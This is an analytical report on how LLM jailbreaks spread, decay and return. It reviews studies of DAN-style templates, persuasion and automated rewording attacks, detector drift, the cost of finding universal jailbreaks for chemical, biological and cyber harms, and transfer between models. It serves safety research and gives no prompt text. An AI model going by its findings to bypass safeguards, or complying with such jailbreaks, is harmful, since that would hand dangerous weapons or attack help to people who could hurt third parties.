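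One company deliberately patches the jailbreak, and a single firm also sets the price in Farmer's model. That firm is a market maker, which fills all the orders and moves the price by a fixed rule that depends only on their total. The important difference is that developers have discretion. They can read the prompts, patch a rare but dangerous jailbreak at once, and leave a popular but mild one alone. The withdrawal of Fable 5, for example, followed a report by researchers, not heavy use of the jailbreak. If developers find most jailbreaks by monitoring traffic, heavy use will still attract their attention, but it can explain only part of how long an attack lasts.

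Attackers also have no fixed stock of wealth to compete over, since one person's successful jailbreak takes nothing directly from another's. Farmer points out that total wealth on paper isn't fixed in a closed market either. Traders exchange a constant amount of money and a constant number of shares, but a rise in the price makes every shareholder richer. His population equations require only that success attracts capital and that more capital eventually reduces success. In the invented example above, attackers share a limited number of uses before detection, which could reduce success in the same way. The comparison does lose Farmer's map of which strategies profit from which others, because one attack family does not normally profit from another, though it might help another by keeping the developer busy.

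Many attackers aren't looking for profit. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. About a quarter had tried to get something the chatbot had at first refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, also lists curiosity and fun as motives, along with concern about the technology. Others want to cause harm or build a reputation. Allodi and colleagues account for reputation by counting "kudos" on hacker forums as a possible form of revenue, and Farmer's equations include money that flows into a strategy for reasons other than profit. So a population model can still apply when motives are mixed, as long as people tend to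 repeat and copy what works.

Curiosity may break that condition, however. People who enjoy the puzzle may lose interest once it is solved, so an attack family could lose users without any patch. Prizes also change the calculation, because a winner's return is the prize minus the cost of the search, however long the jailbreak lasts. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the contest offered $300,000 for tactics that jailbreak leading companies' models. A winning jailbreak may stop working very soon if the organisers pass it to the developer. Researchers who want to test the comparison should therefore record motives where they can, and measure an attack's success rate separately from its popularity.

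The market analogy's hardest problem is that the losses from jailbreaking fall on third parties. A trader who loses money to a strategy can change methods or leave the market, which helps make the strategy less profitable. But the victim of a scam written with a jailbroken model never sees the prompt and has no say in the safeguards. Developers bear some of the damage through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, which may be enough for modelling how attacks spread but not for judging the outcome. As a market becomes more efficient, its prices become more accurate, which helps even people who never trade. A stable balance between attackers and a developer could still leave outsiders suffering serious harm, and one dangerous jailbreak could matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

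Email spam resembles jailbreaking more closely than trading does in several respects, because spammers also copy tricks easily, face filters that other people deliberately update, and harm people who never agreed to take part. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, ran 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007 through SpamAssassin, a filter that tests each message for hundreds of telltale features, and tracked how common each feature was each month. They classed 51% of the features as extinct, 31% as persistent, and the other 18% as fluctuating or mixed. An earlier study by Pu and Webb had found almost the same proportion extinct, 48%, but only 13% persistent. Differences in method may explain part of that gap, and Irwin and Friedman's definition of extinction also included features that had been consistently absent. The filter was changing too, and fewer than half the tests in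 one version of SpamAssassin were still in the next. Spam continued even as many of its tricks disappeared. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, analysed 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013 and described spam as continually changing in an arms race with the filters. Similarly, the decline of one jailbreak family would be poor evidence that jailbreaking as a whole was declining.

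### Four predictions

Jailbreaks would also stop working if developers simply got better at building safeguards. Under this kind of engineering progress, safeguards improve steadily, old repairs stay in place, and the number of people using an attack has little effect on how long it keeps working. In an adaptive ecology, attackers go where defences are weak and developers strengthen whatever is under attack. Four predictions would help to tell the two apart.

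1. Wide use shortens an attack's life. Of two jailbreaks that are equally dangerous and equally easy to block, the one with more users should fail first. Under plain engineering progress, both should last until the next general improvement. The test should use the number of attempts per day soon after the jailbreak appears. Total attempts would mislead, because a jailbreak that survives for longer has more time to accumulate them.

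2. Blocked families return in altered form. After a patch, attackers should rework the same idea until some version succeeds. If the developer had repaired the underlying weakness, rewording would not help. Timm and colleagues relied on ideas outliving exact prompts when they built their test, but this was a working assumption and they did not measure it over time. Researchers would have to define each family before looking at the results, since almost any new jailbreak resembles some older one.

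3. Old families return when defences move elsewhere. Developers have limited staff and can tolerate only so many false positives, so they may relax an old protection while dealing with a new threat. An old jailbreak should then work again, without alteration, and regain users. Plain engineering progress gives no reason to expect this, which makes it the most telling of the four predictions. But retraining can also undo an old repair by accident. The ecological explanation would need evidence that the developer had shifted its defences and that attackers had noticed.

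4. New attacks cost more to find as the easy ones go. Attackers try cheap ideas first, and patches remove them. Rising costs alone would not settle the matter, because better engineering also makes a model harder to break. In an ecology, though, the cost should also fall when a developer adds something new, such as the ability to read images, that opens up methods nobody has tried, much as changes in the economy open up new trades. A fair test would keep the search method constant, since better software could make jailbreaks cheaper to find even while the safeguards were improving.

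## Do jailbreaks rise and decay? The measured record

Researchers have recorded when people posted jailbreaks online, how many votes each one received on a website, and how well old jailbreaks worked on newer models. But no published study appears to have followed the same jailbreaks from first use to failure while counting their users. The two most detailed records cover 2023, and the models in them are long out of date. These records are still the best evidence of how jailbreaks spread among ordinary users, because most later studies test attacks that researchers chose or generated themselves.

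### The first year of public jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, prompt-sharing websites, the chat service Discord and two open datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the people who posted jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts that shared one did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. One Discord user posted 36 over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

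Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of jailbreaks, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups. These groups are narrower than attack families. Several of the largest were versions of "Do Anything Now" that differed enough in wording to count separately.

About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days from first posting to last. The 11 largest groups averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. The group containing the original "Do Anything Now" prompt ran from January 8 to October 11, 2023.

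These figures show how long people kept posting the prompts, whether or not the prompts still worked. The way of counting also exaggerates the difference between small and large groups, because two postings are less likely than 40 to be spread over many months, even if people post at random. Three of the 11 large groups were still gaining prompts when the collection ended in December 2023, so 208 days underestimates how long such groups last. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompt that works gets shared and reworked while others soon vanish, and that OpenAI's patches may have ended the original "Do Anything Now" group. Both explanations are plausible, but the posting dates cannot confirm them.

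Jailbreaks also moved between platforms. Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. On the largest of these, FlowGPT, users had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a kind of service. A group of jailbreaks typically reached websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. The group that Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy" was on Discord for 109 days before it reached a website and 142 days before it reached Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest that the delay was deliberate, because users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly in case someone detected them.

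These users evidently believed that publicity shortens a jailbreak's life. Their secrecy also makes decline hard to measure. If a group of jailbreaks moved from Reddit to a private server, a researcher watching only Reddit would conclude that the group had died out.

### A sudden drop in GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the jailbreaks worked. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large groups, combined each with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and asked every question five times. They ran this test on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time. They also tested 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller groups. The table shows the share of questions that each version answered.

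| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because the restricted subjects included legal advice, financial advice and political lobbying, which the model often helped with anyway. Jailbreaks made more difference on dangerous subjects. The March version answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity when asked directly, and an average of 51.7% when given a jailbreak from the large groups.

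The average success rate for the large groups fell by 1.4 percentage points between March and June, then by 56.8 points between June and November. If growing use or steady improvements in training had gradually weakened the jailbreaks, more of the fall should have come in the first period, when "Do Anything Now" was already spreading widely. The prompts also failed together, although they came from groups with different histories and ideas. By November, 71% of the 55 prompts from the large groups worked less than a tenth of the time.

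OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. In November, the model answered only 10.3% of questions with a typical jailbreak, compared with 41.6% without one. Shen and colleagues then attached some of the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, and the model still refused. OpenAI had not announced such a safeguard, so this is an inference from the model's behaviour.

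Three versions are too few to date the drop precisely. The figures fit a drop in one release, a drop over several, or a smooth decline between June and November. A single large patch is a simpler explanation than a smooth decline, which would have had to begin just after the June version and affect dozens of different prompts at once. If a single patch did cause the drop, the pattern differs from the slow, partial decay of published trading strategies.

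The patch was also less effective than the drop suggests, because it blocked particular wordings but left much of the weakness they exploited. Shen and colleagues used software to reword the jailbreaks and tried them again on the November version. The most effective kind of rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, a little over half the March rate. Changing 5% of the words raised the best result from 47.7% to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's success rate.

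### Ten months of changing fashions

Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, after a check removed many prompts that could not be reused with other questions. Most of the others were copies of 76 exploits from the JailbreakChat website, each copy paired with a different harmful question.

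Piet and colleagues plotted five popular templates from this record. Each template's share of the daily sample changed as newer favourites displaced older ones. "Dev Mode v2", for instance, was at the top of the website on June 9.

They then trained a small language model on the first month of data to tell jailbreaks from harmless requests, and left it unchanged for the remaining nine months. The proportion of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, a large increase for a company that needs to catch nearly all of them. But the detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks at the end of the year, so most of them must have looked much like those from the first month.

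The detector could keep up with this gradual change almost unaided. Every week, Piet and colleagues had the current detector label the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests, then trained a new detector on all the labels so far, including any wrong ones. At a setting that blocked one harmless request in 1,000, the retrained detectors missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the unchanged detector missed about 4%. Retraining on correct labels did no better, because each week's jailbreaks were so similar to the previous week's that the detector hardly ever mislabelled them.

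The method did not always help, however. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of correct labels instead of a month, and retrained every two months, the detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks at a slightly looser setting, the same share as with no retraining. With correct labels on the same schedule, it caught 99.6%.

New kinds of attack were a more serious problem. Piet and colleagues tried two families of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from their data. The weekly retrained detector caught only 10% of the attempts that drew a harmful reply in one family and 14% in the other. A second system caught 51% and 79%. It separates a suspected exploit from its question, tries the exploit with ten other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. Because it tests what a jailbreak does, it depends less on familiar wording. The slow drift of 2023 therefore occurred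 within familiar families, and a detector that could follow it would probably have missed a new family when it first appeared.

### What website votes leave out

The succession of popular templates resembles the rise and fall of trading strategies, but much of it depends on how Piet and colleagues built the data. They had no record of how often people used each JailbreakChat prompt, so they simulated daily use from the website's vote counts, preserved in 188 archived copies. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks. On average, half of the draws represented novices, who favour prompts with many votes, and half represented experienced users, who favour prompts that are gaining votes fastest. These are reasonable guesses about how people choose, but no one has checked them against real traffic.

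The simulation also left out the rise. Piet and colleagues treated the day on which each prompt received the most net votes (votes for minus votes against) as the day it first appeared, and discarded everything earlier. This suited their purpose of finding when a jailbreak became widely known. But each prompt's record therefore starts at its peak, so some decline in votes was bound to follow, whatever happened to the jailbreak.

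It is also unclear how many new prompts the website received. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, whereas Piet and colleagues say maintenance continued into 2024. If no new prompts arrived after May 2023, any later changes in popularity on the site must reflect changing votes for old prompts.

Most importantly, a prompt's popularity doesn't measure how well it works. JailbreakChat listed its most popular prompts first, so visitors were likely to see, try and vote for those that already had many votes. A prompt could also fall out of fashion because a newer or funnier one appeared. Shen and colleagues' test gives some support for this, since the average success of the large groups barely changed between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. If the favourites changed that spring, widespread failure was probably not the reason.

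The rising miss rate of the unchanged detector has a similar limitation. It shows that the jailbreaks in circulation grew less like those of the first month, but not that the early ones had stopped working. It also does not show how attackers would respond to the detector, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about it or do not try to evade it. If a company used such a detector, attackers would soon notice which prompts it blocked, and might then change their prompts much faster than they did in 2023.

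### Old attacks on newer models

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly comes from running the same attacks on models of different ages. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried 11 published attacks, including "Do Anything Now", on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest among models of the same series.

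This is evidence that jailbreaks decay, but the attackers in the test did not adapt. Huang and colleagues prepared the attack prompts with the help of two older models, so nobody had adjusted the prompts to newer models. Low success did not always mean better safeguards either. Some small models resisted only because they could not follow the jailbreak's complicated instructions.

Several attacks also did much worse than their inventors had reported, partly because Huang and colleagues defined success more strictly. Many replies sounded cooperative but did not answer the original question, and earlier judges had counted some of these as jailbreaks. A researcher who compared the first report of an attack with a later test might therefore mistake the correction of an inflated success rate for a decline in the attack's effectiveness, as can happen with trading strategies found by data mining.

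The choice of judge can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks written in languages that are rare in training data. The success rate was 96.0% when software searched the replies for certain keywords, and 2.7% when a language model scored the replies against detailed instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

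Drawing one curve through rates from different studies would therefore be a mistake. *PrompTrend* (2025) monitored online communities and reports that jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. These rates are far below the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues measured on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Some of the gap probably reflects a real decline, but the models, questions and judges were all different. *PrompTrend* is more useful on where jailbreaks come from. Discord supplied 42.9% of the jailbreaks it found for the first time, so chat groups were still an important source two years after Shen and colleagues described them.

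In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent the same 7,826 harmful requests to three successive Claude models and used the same five judge models, each from a different company, to rate the replies. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
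| Fixed templates, including role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search that rewrites prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates, including prompts in the style of "Do Anything Now", have almost stopped working, with 97 confirmed successes in nearly 94,000 attempts on the two models they were tried on. Success rates for the other two families fell from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then rose again. A study that ended with Fable 5 would have found steady decay in all three.

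In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) described an attack that had not decayed at all. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of their requests, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Using it took about 15 minutes of effort, and the answers were nearly as good as the model's normal ones. The jailbreak is written as if the model were in an unrestricted test mode, an idea that also appears in one of the large groups from 2023.

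Nobody can patch the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter at any time. The jailbreak still worked there because DeepSeek had not blocked it, even though it was public. This shows that a jailbreak can keep working even when it is old and public, and that a newer model can inherit its predecessor's weakness even if it refuses plain requests perfectly. The tests covered one jailbreak on one company's model, so they do not show how common this is.

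### Prediction 1: wide use shortens an attack's life

In the posting dates from 2023, large groups lasted five times as long as small ones. This seems to contradict the first prediction, but groups that lasted longer also had more time to grow.

The GPT-3.5 test offers a better comparison. Between the June and November versions, average success fell by about 85% for the large groups and 74% for the smaller ones. Three prompts from the smaller groups, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time, while the best prompt from the large groups worked less than half the time. We would expect this if OpenAI had concentrated on the jailbreaks it saw most often.

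The difference is modest, though, and could be due to luck. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups and only 55 from the large ones. If three in every 129 prompts were exceptionally durable, a random sample of 55 would contain none about a quarter of the time. The large groups may also have been easier to block, because their prompts shared so much wording that a filter trained on some would recognise the others. Almost all the prompts failed in the same period, so the test cannot show which failed first.

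The DeepSeek case shows that wide use can shorten a jailbreak's life only if the developer watches for jailbreaks and acts on what it finds.

The first prediction therefore has weak support from one test, but it has not had a proper trial. That would require daily counts of jailbreak attempts. AI companies may have these counts, but no published study appears to use them.

### Prediction 2: blocked families return in altered form

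This prediction has the most evidence. After OpenAI's patch, rewording the jailbreaks restored over half of their original success on average. The unchanged detector from 2023 could still recognise most jailbreaks nine months later, so people must have been recycling a limited stock of ideas.

We lack good evidence that real attackers responded to patches by rewording their prompts. Shen and colleagues reworded the jailbreaks themselves. They did find that jailbreaks generally grew longer from month to month in 2023, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Users may have been elaborating their prompts to get past new safeguards. But longer prompts were not reliably more successful, and the pattern could also have arisen if different people were posting in those months.

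Results on recent Claude models show how far a family of jailbreaks can decline when it does not change. Fixed templates hardly ever worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, while automated attacks that could rewrite their prompts succeeded about 5% to 9% of the time, usually within the first one or two revisions. Franco attributes these successes to how the attacks framed a request, since disguising the text with codes or templates had almost stopped working. Franco did not classify the successful prompts as new ideas or as adapted from blocked ones, so it isn't clear which they were.

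The central idea of the jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro dates from 2023, but the jailbreak is not an example of this kind of return, because it needed no changes and there is no sign that DeepSeek had ever blocked it.

There is good evidence from 2023 that blocked jailbreaks could return in altered form, but weaker evidence that attackers regularly brought them back. For 2026, there is evidence that reworked attacks succeed where unchanged ones fail, but no record of how well a single family of jailbreaks worked before a patch, just after it and some months later.

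### Prediction 3: old families return when defences move elsewhere

Persuasion is the only jailbreak in the measured record that may have declined and then recovered. These attacks present a harmful request in a sympathetic or professional light, and researchers had described them by 2024. They had almost stopped working on Fable 5, where 0.42% succeeded, but the rate rose to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Over the same update, the success rate of automated search on requests that endangered children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. At first sight, Anthropic had strengthened its defences in one area while they weakened in another.

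Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model to write the prompts. A more skilful attacker would have raised the success rate even if the safeguards had stayed the same. Franco argues that this is unlikely to explain the whole change, because a better attacker should have improved all the attacks, and some got worse. But Franco has not rerun the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker, and defends only the direction of the change, not its size.

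Fable 5.1 also replied more often, returning some text to 76% of the attempts in the persuasion and search tests, compared with 56% for Fable 5. A developer might well make such a change to reduce false positives, and it would give attackers more chances. The higher reply rate explains much of the difference in automated search, but not the difference in persuasion, where the success rate among requests that got a reply still rose from 0.7% to 9.5%.

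Even if the safeguards did weaken, that would be only half of what the prediction requires. The change could have been an accident, and Franco's results don't show that Anthropic moved effort from defending against persuasion to child safety. They also don't show that users noticed and went back to persuasion, because all the attacks came from Franco's own software. The attack prompts were newly written, whereas the prediction is about old jailbreaks working again unchanged.

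The third prediction is therefore untested, though one case suggests it may be right. Half of it would be fairly easy to test. Shen and colleagues released their collection of jailbreaks, so a researcher could run the same prompts on every new model for several years, using the same questions and the same judge. If the success rate fell and later recovered, at least one protection must have weakened. Only the developers' traffic records could show whether attackers had responded.

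## What a jailbreak costs to find and how many models it opens

Anyone with access to a model can test the fourth prediction, that new attacks get harder to find as the easy ones run out, without a developer's traffic records. They can try to jailbreak the model and record how much time or money the search took. They can then try the same jailbreak on other models, since one that works on several is worth more to the person who found it.

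### Why cost says more than a success rate

An attack success rate is measured at a single level of effort. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it reported rates of 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the first model and 49 on the second. A patient person could make 49 attempts in an afternoon, so the gap between the two rates matters less than it seems.

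An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A rate of 1.4% could mean that every jailbreak works 1.4% of the time, or that 1.4% of jailbreaks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker can search for a working jailbreak and then reuse it for every later question, whereas in the first they have to start again each time.

In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of exchanges if each one needs its own jailbreak. That is true if one failure ends the attempt, since a method that works 90% of the time gets through 50 exchanges in a row only 0.5% of the time. If the attacker can retry a failed exchange, the effort grows only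 in proportion to the number of exchanges, though it could still be many times the effort of finding one universal jailbreak.

Cost to jailbreak is the expert time or money needed to find a working universal jailbreak. It takes account of both persistence and reuse, and is the closest equivalent in jailbreaking to market efficiency. In a highly efficient market, nobody can profit from news that everyone has read, and finding a mispriced share takes expensive research. Similarly, jailbreaks copied from a public forum fail on a well-defended model, and finding one that works takes skilled effort.

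The effort needed to find a jailbreak and the number of models it works on both depend on who is searching. A model that would take a novice months to break might take a well-equipped expert an hour, much as a market can be efficient with respect to published accounts but not private information.

### How long experts take

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. On the later one they had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks were about equally effective. The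 institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute does not name them, so they may come from different companies. Davies, who works on these tests, calls the time taken to find a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". That time depends on who is searching and what they already know from earlier models.

The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information nearly as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. Safeguards had therefore made jailbreaks harder to find but had not made any model secure against experts.

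Protection also varied widely between subjects and between companies. In a December 2025 talk, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Subjects differ partly because developers build some monitoring systems to detect a single kind of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without hindering ordinary users.

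More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a test of hard science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Both the institute and Davies conclude that safeguards improved mainly because companies put money and effort into them. These results give little support to the expectation that models would learn to recognise manipulation as they became more intelligent.

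### A price in dollars

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that gives the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. Timm and colleagues tested four leading models with the 1,000 random combinations of known techniques described earlier, plus 500 combinations chosen by one experienced red teamer. The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, as well as cyberattacks.

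Timm and colleagues tested the combinations in stages because trying every one on every request would have taken too many queries. They first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and kept it if it worked on at least half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests and again kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tested what was left on all 72 requests on the subject and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75%. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

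| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert and random combinations tended to succeed on the same subjects, so the red teamer seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

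Each average in the table is the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first. Their estimate assumes an attacker who tests random combinations one at a time, drops those that fail a quick screen, runs the rest on about 100 requests, and stops at the first success.

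| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a lower bound. When a random search finds nothing, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that searches of the same size would average no more than about three successes. Timm and colleagues calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The true cost could be much higher, or there might be no jailbreak to find. The same bound applies to the two weaker models in biology, which fits the institute's finding that developers defend biology best.

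The absolute figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Without the quick screen, the estimate for cyberattacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $581 to about $6,200. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. That makes cyberattacks the cheapest of that model's subjects, but in the table they are the most expensive of the four that broke. One likely reason is that the table's estimates discount near-duplicates, and many of the cyberattack jailbreaks may have been versions of one idea. But the order of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried.

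FAR.AI also warns in its announcement that these figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. A jailbreak that cost $58 to find could sell for much more, or not sell at all.

"None found" applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance and left out methods that adapt to the target's replies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that testers have since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The automated judges also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, so even the weaker models probably had more working jailbreaks than the table shows. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, but Gray Swan's single-attempt rates can't be converted into the cost of finding a jailbreak for them.

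### When one jailbreak works on several models

A jailbreak found on one model transfers if it also works on another. Transfer makes the search more worthwhile for the attacker because a single search gives access to several models. If one developer patches the jailbreak, the attacker can still use it on other models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak lasts 30 days on average on any one model, that the risk of a patch is the same every day, and that developers patch independently. An attacker who can use the jailbreak on two models has access to at least one of them for 45 days on average, and with three models for 55 days, or 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3). Each further model adds less time than the one before. The lone user described earlier, who needed a $278 jailbreak to last 93 days to recover its cost, would need it to work on about 12 models. Someone who sells access benefits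 more, because customers are less likely to leave when the jailbreak stops working on one model.

These gains shrink if developers learn of jailbreaks at the same time. FAR.AI, for instance, sent its full findings to the leading companies before publishing. If those companies all patched a jailbreak in the same week, it would last hardly any longer for an attacker who could use it on five models than for one who could use it on only one.

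How often jailbreaks transfer depends partly on how alike the models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open-weight models. They measured similarity by checking whether two models treated the same harmless prompts as close in meaning. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another, and this was most predictable between similar models. When they trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers, the two became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better between them, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer. A company that trains its model on a competitor's answers may therefore make it vulnerable to some of the same jailbreaks.

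But even models trained on the same data can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A model usually learns from a huge collection of text in pretraining, then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in post-training. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text, then made two versions of each model by running the same post-training twice, separately. Runs on the same text differed only in random details, such as the order in which the model read it. They then tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and compared how often each prompt got past a refusal.

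| What two models shared | Correlation between the prompts that broke them | Reliable prompts that stayed reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked on both models to the same relative degree. A "reliable" prompt is one that worked at least nine times in ten. Changing the pretraining run made far more difference than changing the text. The best jailbreak template for one model was also the best for its partner in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text. So some of a model's weaknesses are due to chance in its training run, and another run would have produced different ones.

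The strongest attacks still transferred well. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on each model and tried them on a model from a separate run, where they worked only about 7% less often. An attacker who switches models may find that a different jailbreak works best, but the old one will probably still be useful. A developer that builds several products on one pretraining run should expect them to share most of their weaknesses, at least until it gives them different safeguards.

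These models had a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models, and no classifiers. The study also measured whether a model refused, not whether its answer would help anyone. FAR.AI's results suggest how jailbreaks transfer between full commercial systems. Of the same 500 expert combinations, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two weakly defended systems. At least 116 must therefore have been universal on both, though not necessarily for the same subject. None was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which are strongly defended.

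Shared weaknesses also mean that one new jailbreak technique could work on many models in the same week, much as losses spread among hedge funds with common holdings in August 2007. A single model's success rate doesn't measure this risk.

### The weakest capable model

FAR.AI argues in its announcement that AI security as a whole depends on the weakest leading model attackers can reach. Someone refused by one model is likely to try others until they give up, attract the attention of a company's security staff, or find a model they can break.

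If attackers behave this way, the lowest cost in each row of the table above is the one that matters for that subject. For chemical threats, that is $102, on Grok 4.5. Doubling the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 would leave this minimum unchanged. Repairing Grok 4.5 alone would raise it only to $307, the cost on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the attacker would pay more than $14,200 only after both companies had repaired their models. The true minimum may be lower still, since the leaderboard covers only four models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which it leaves out, was broken with an old public jailbreak in about 15 minutes, and the institute found open-weight models especially easy to attack in general.

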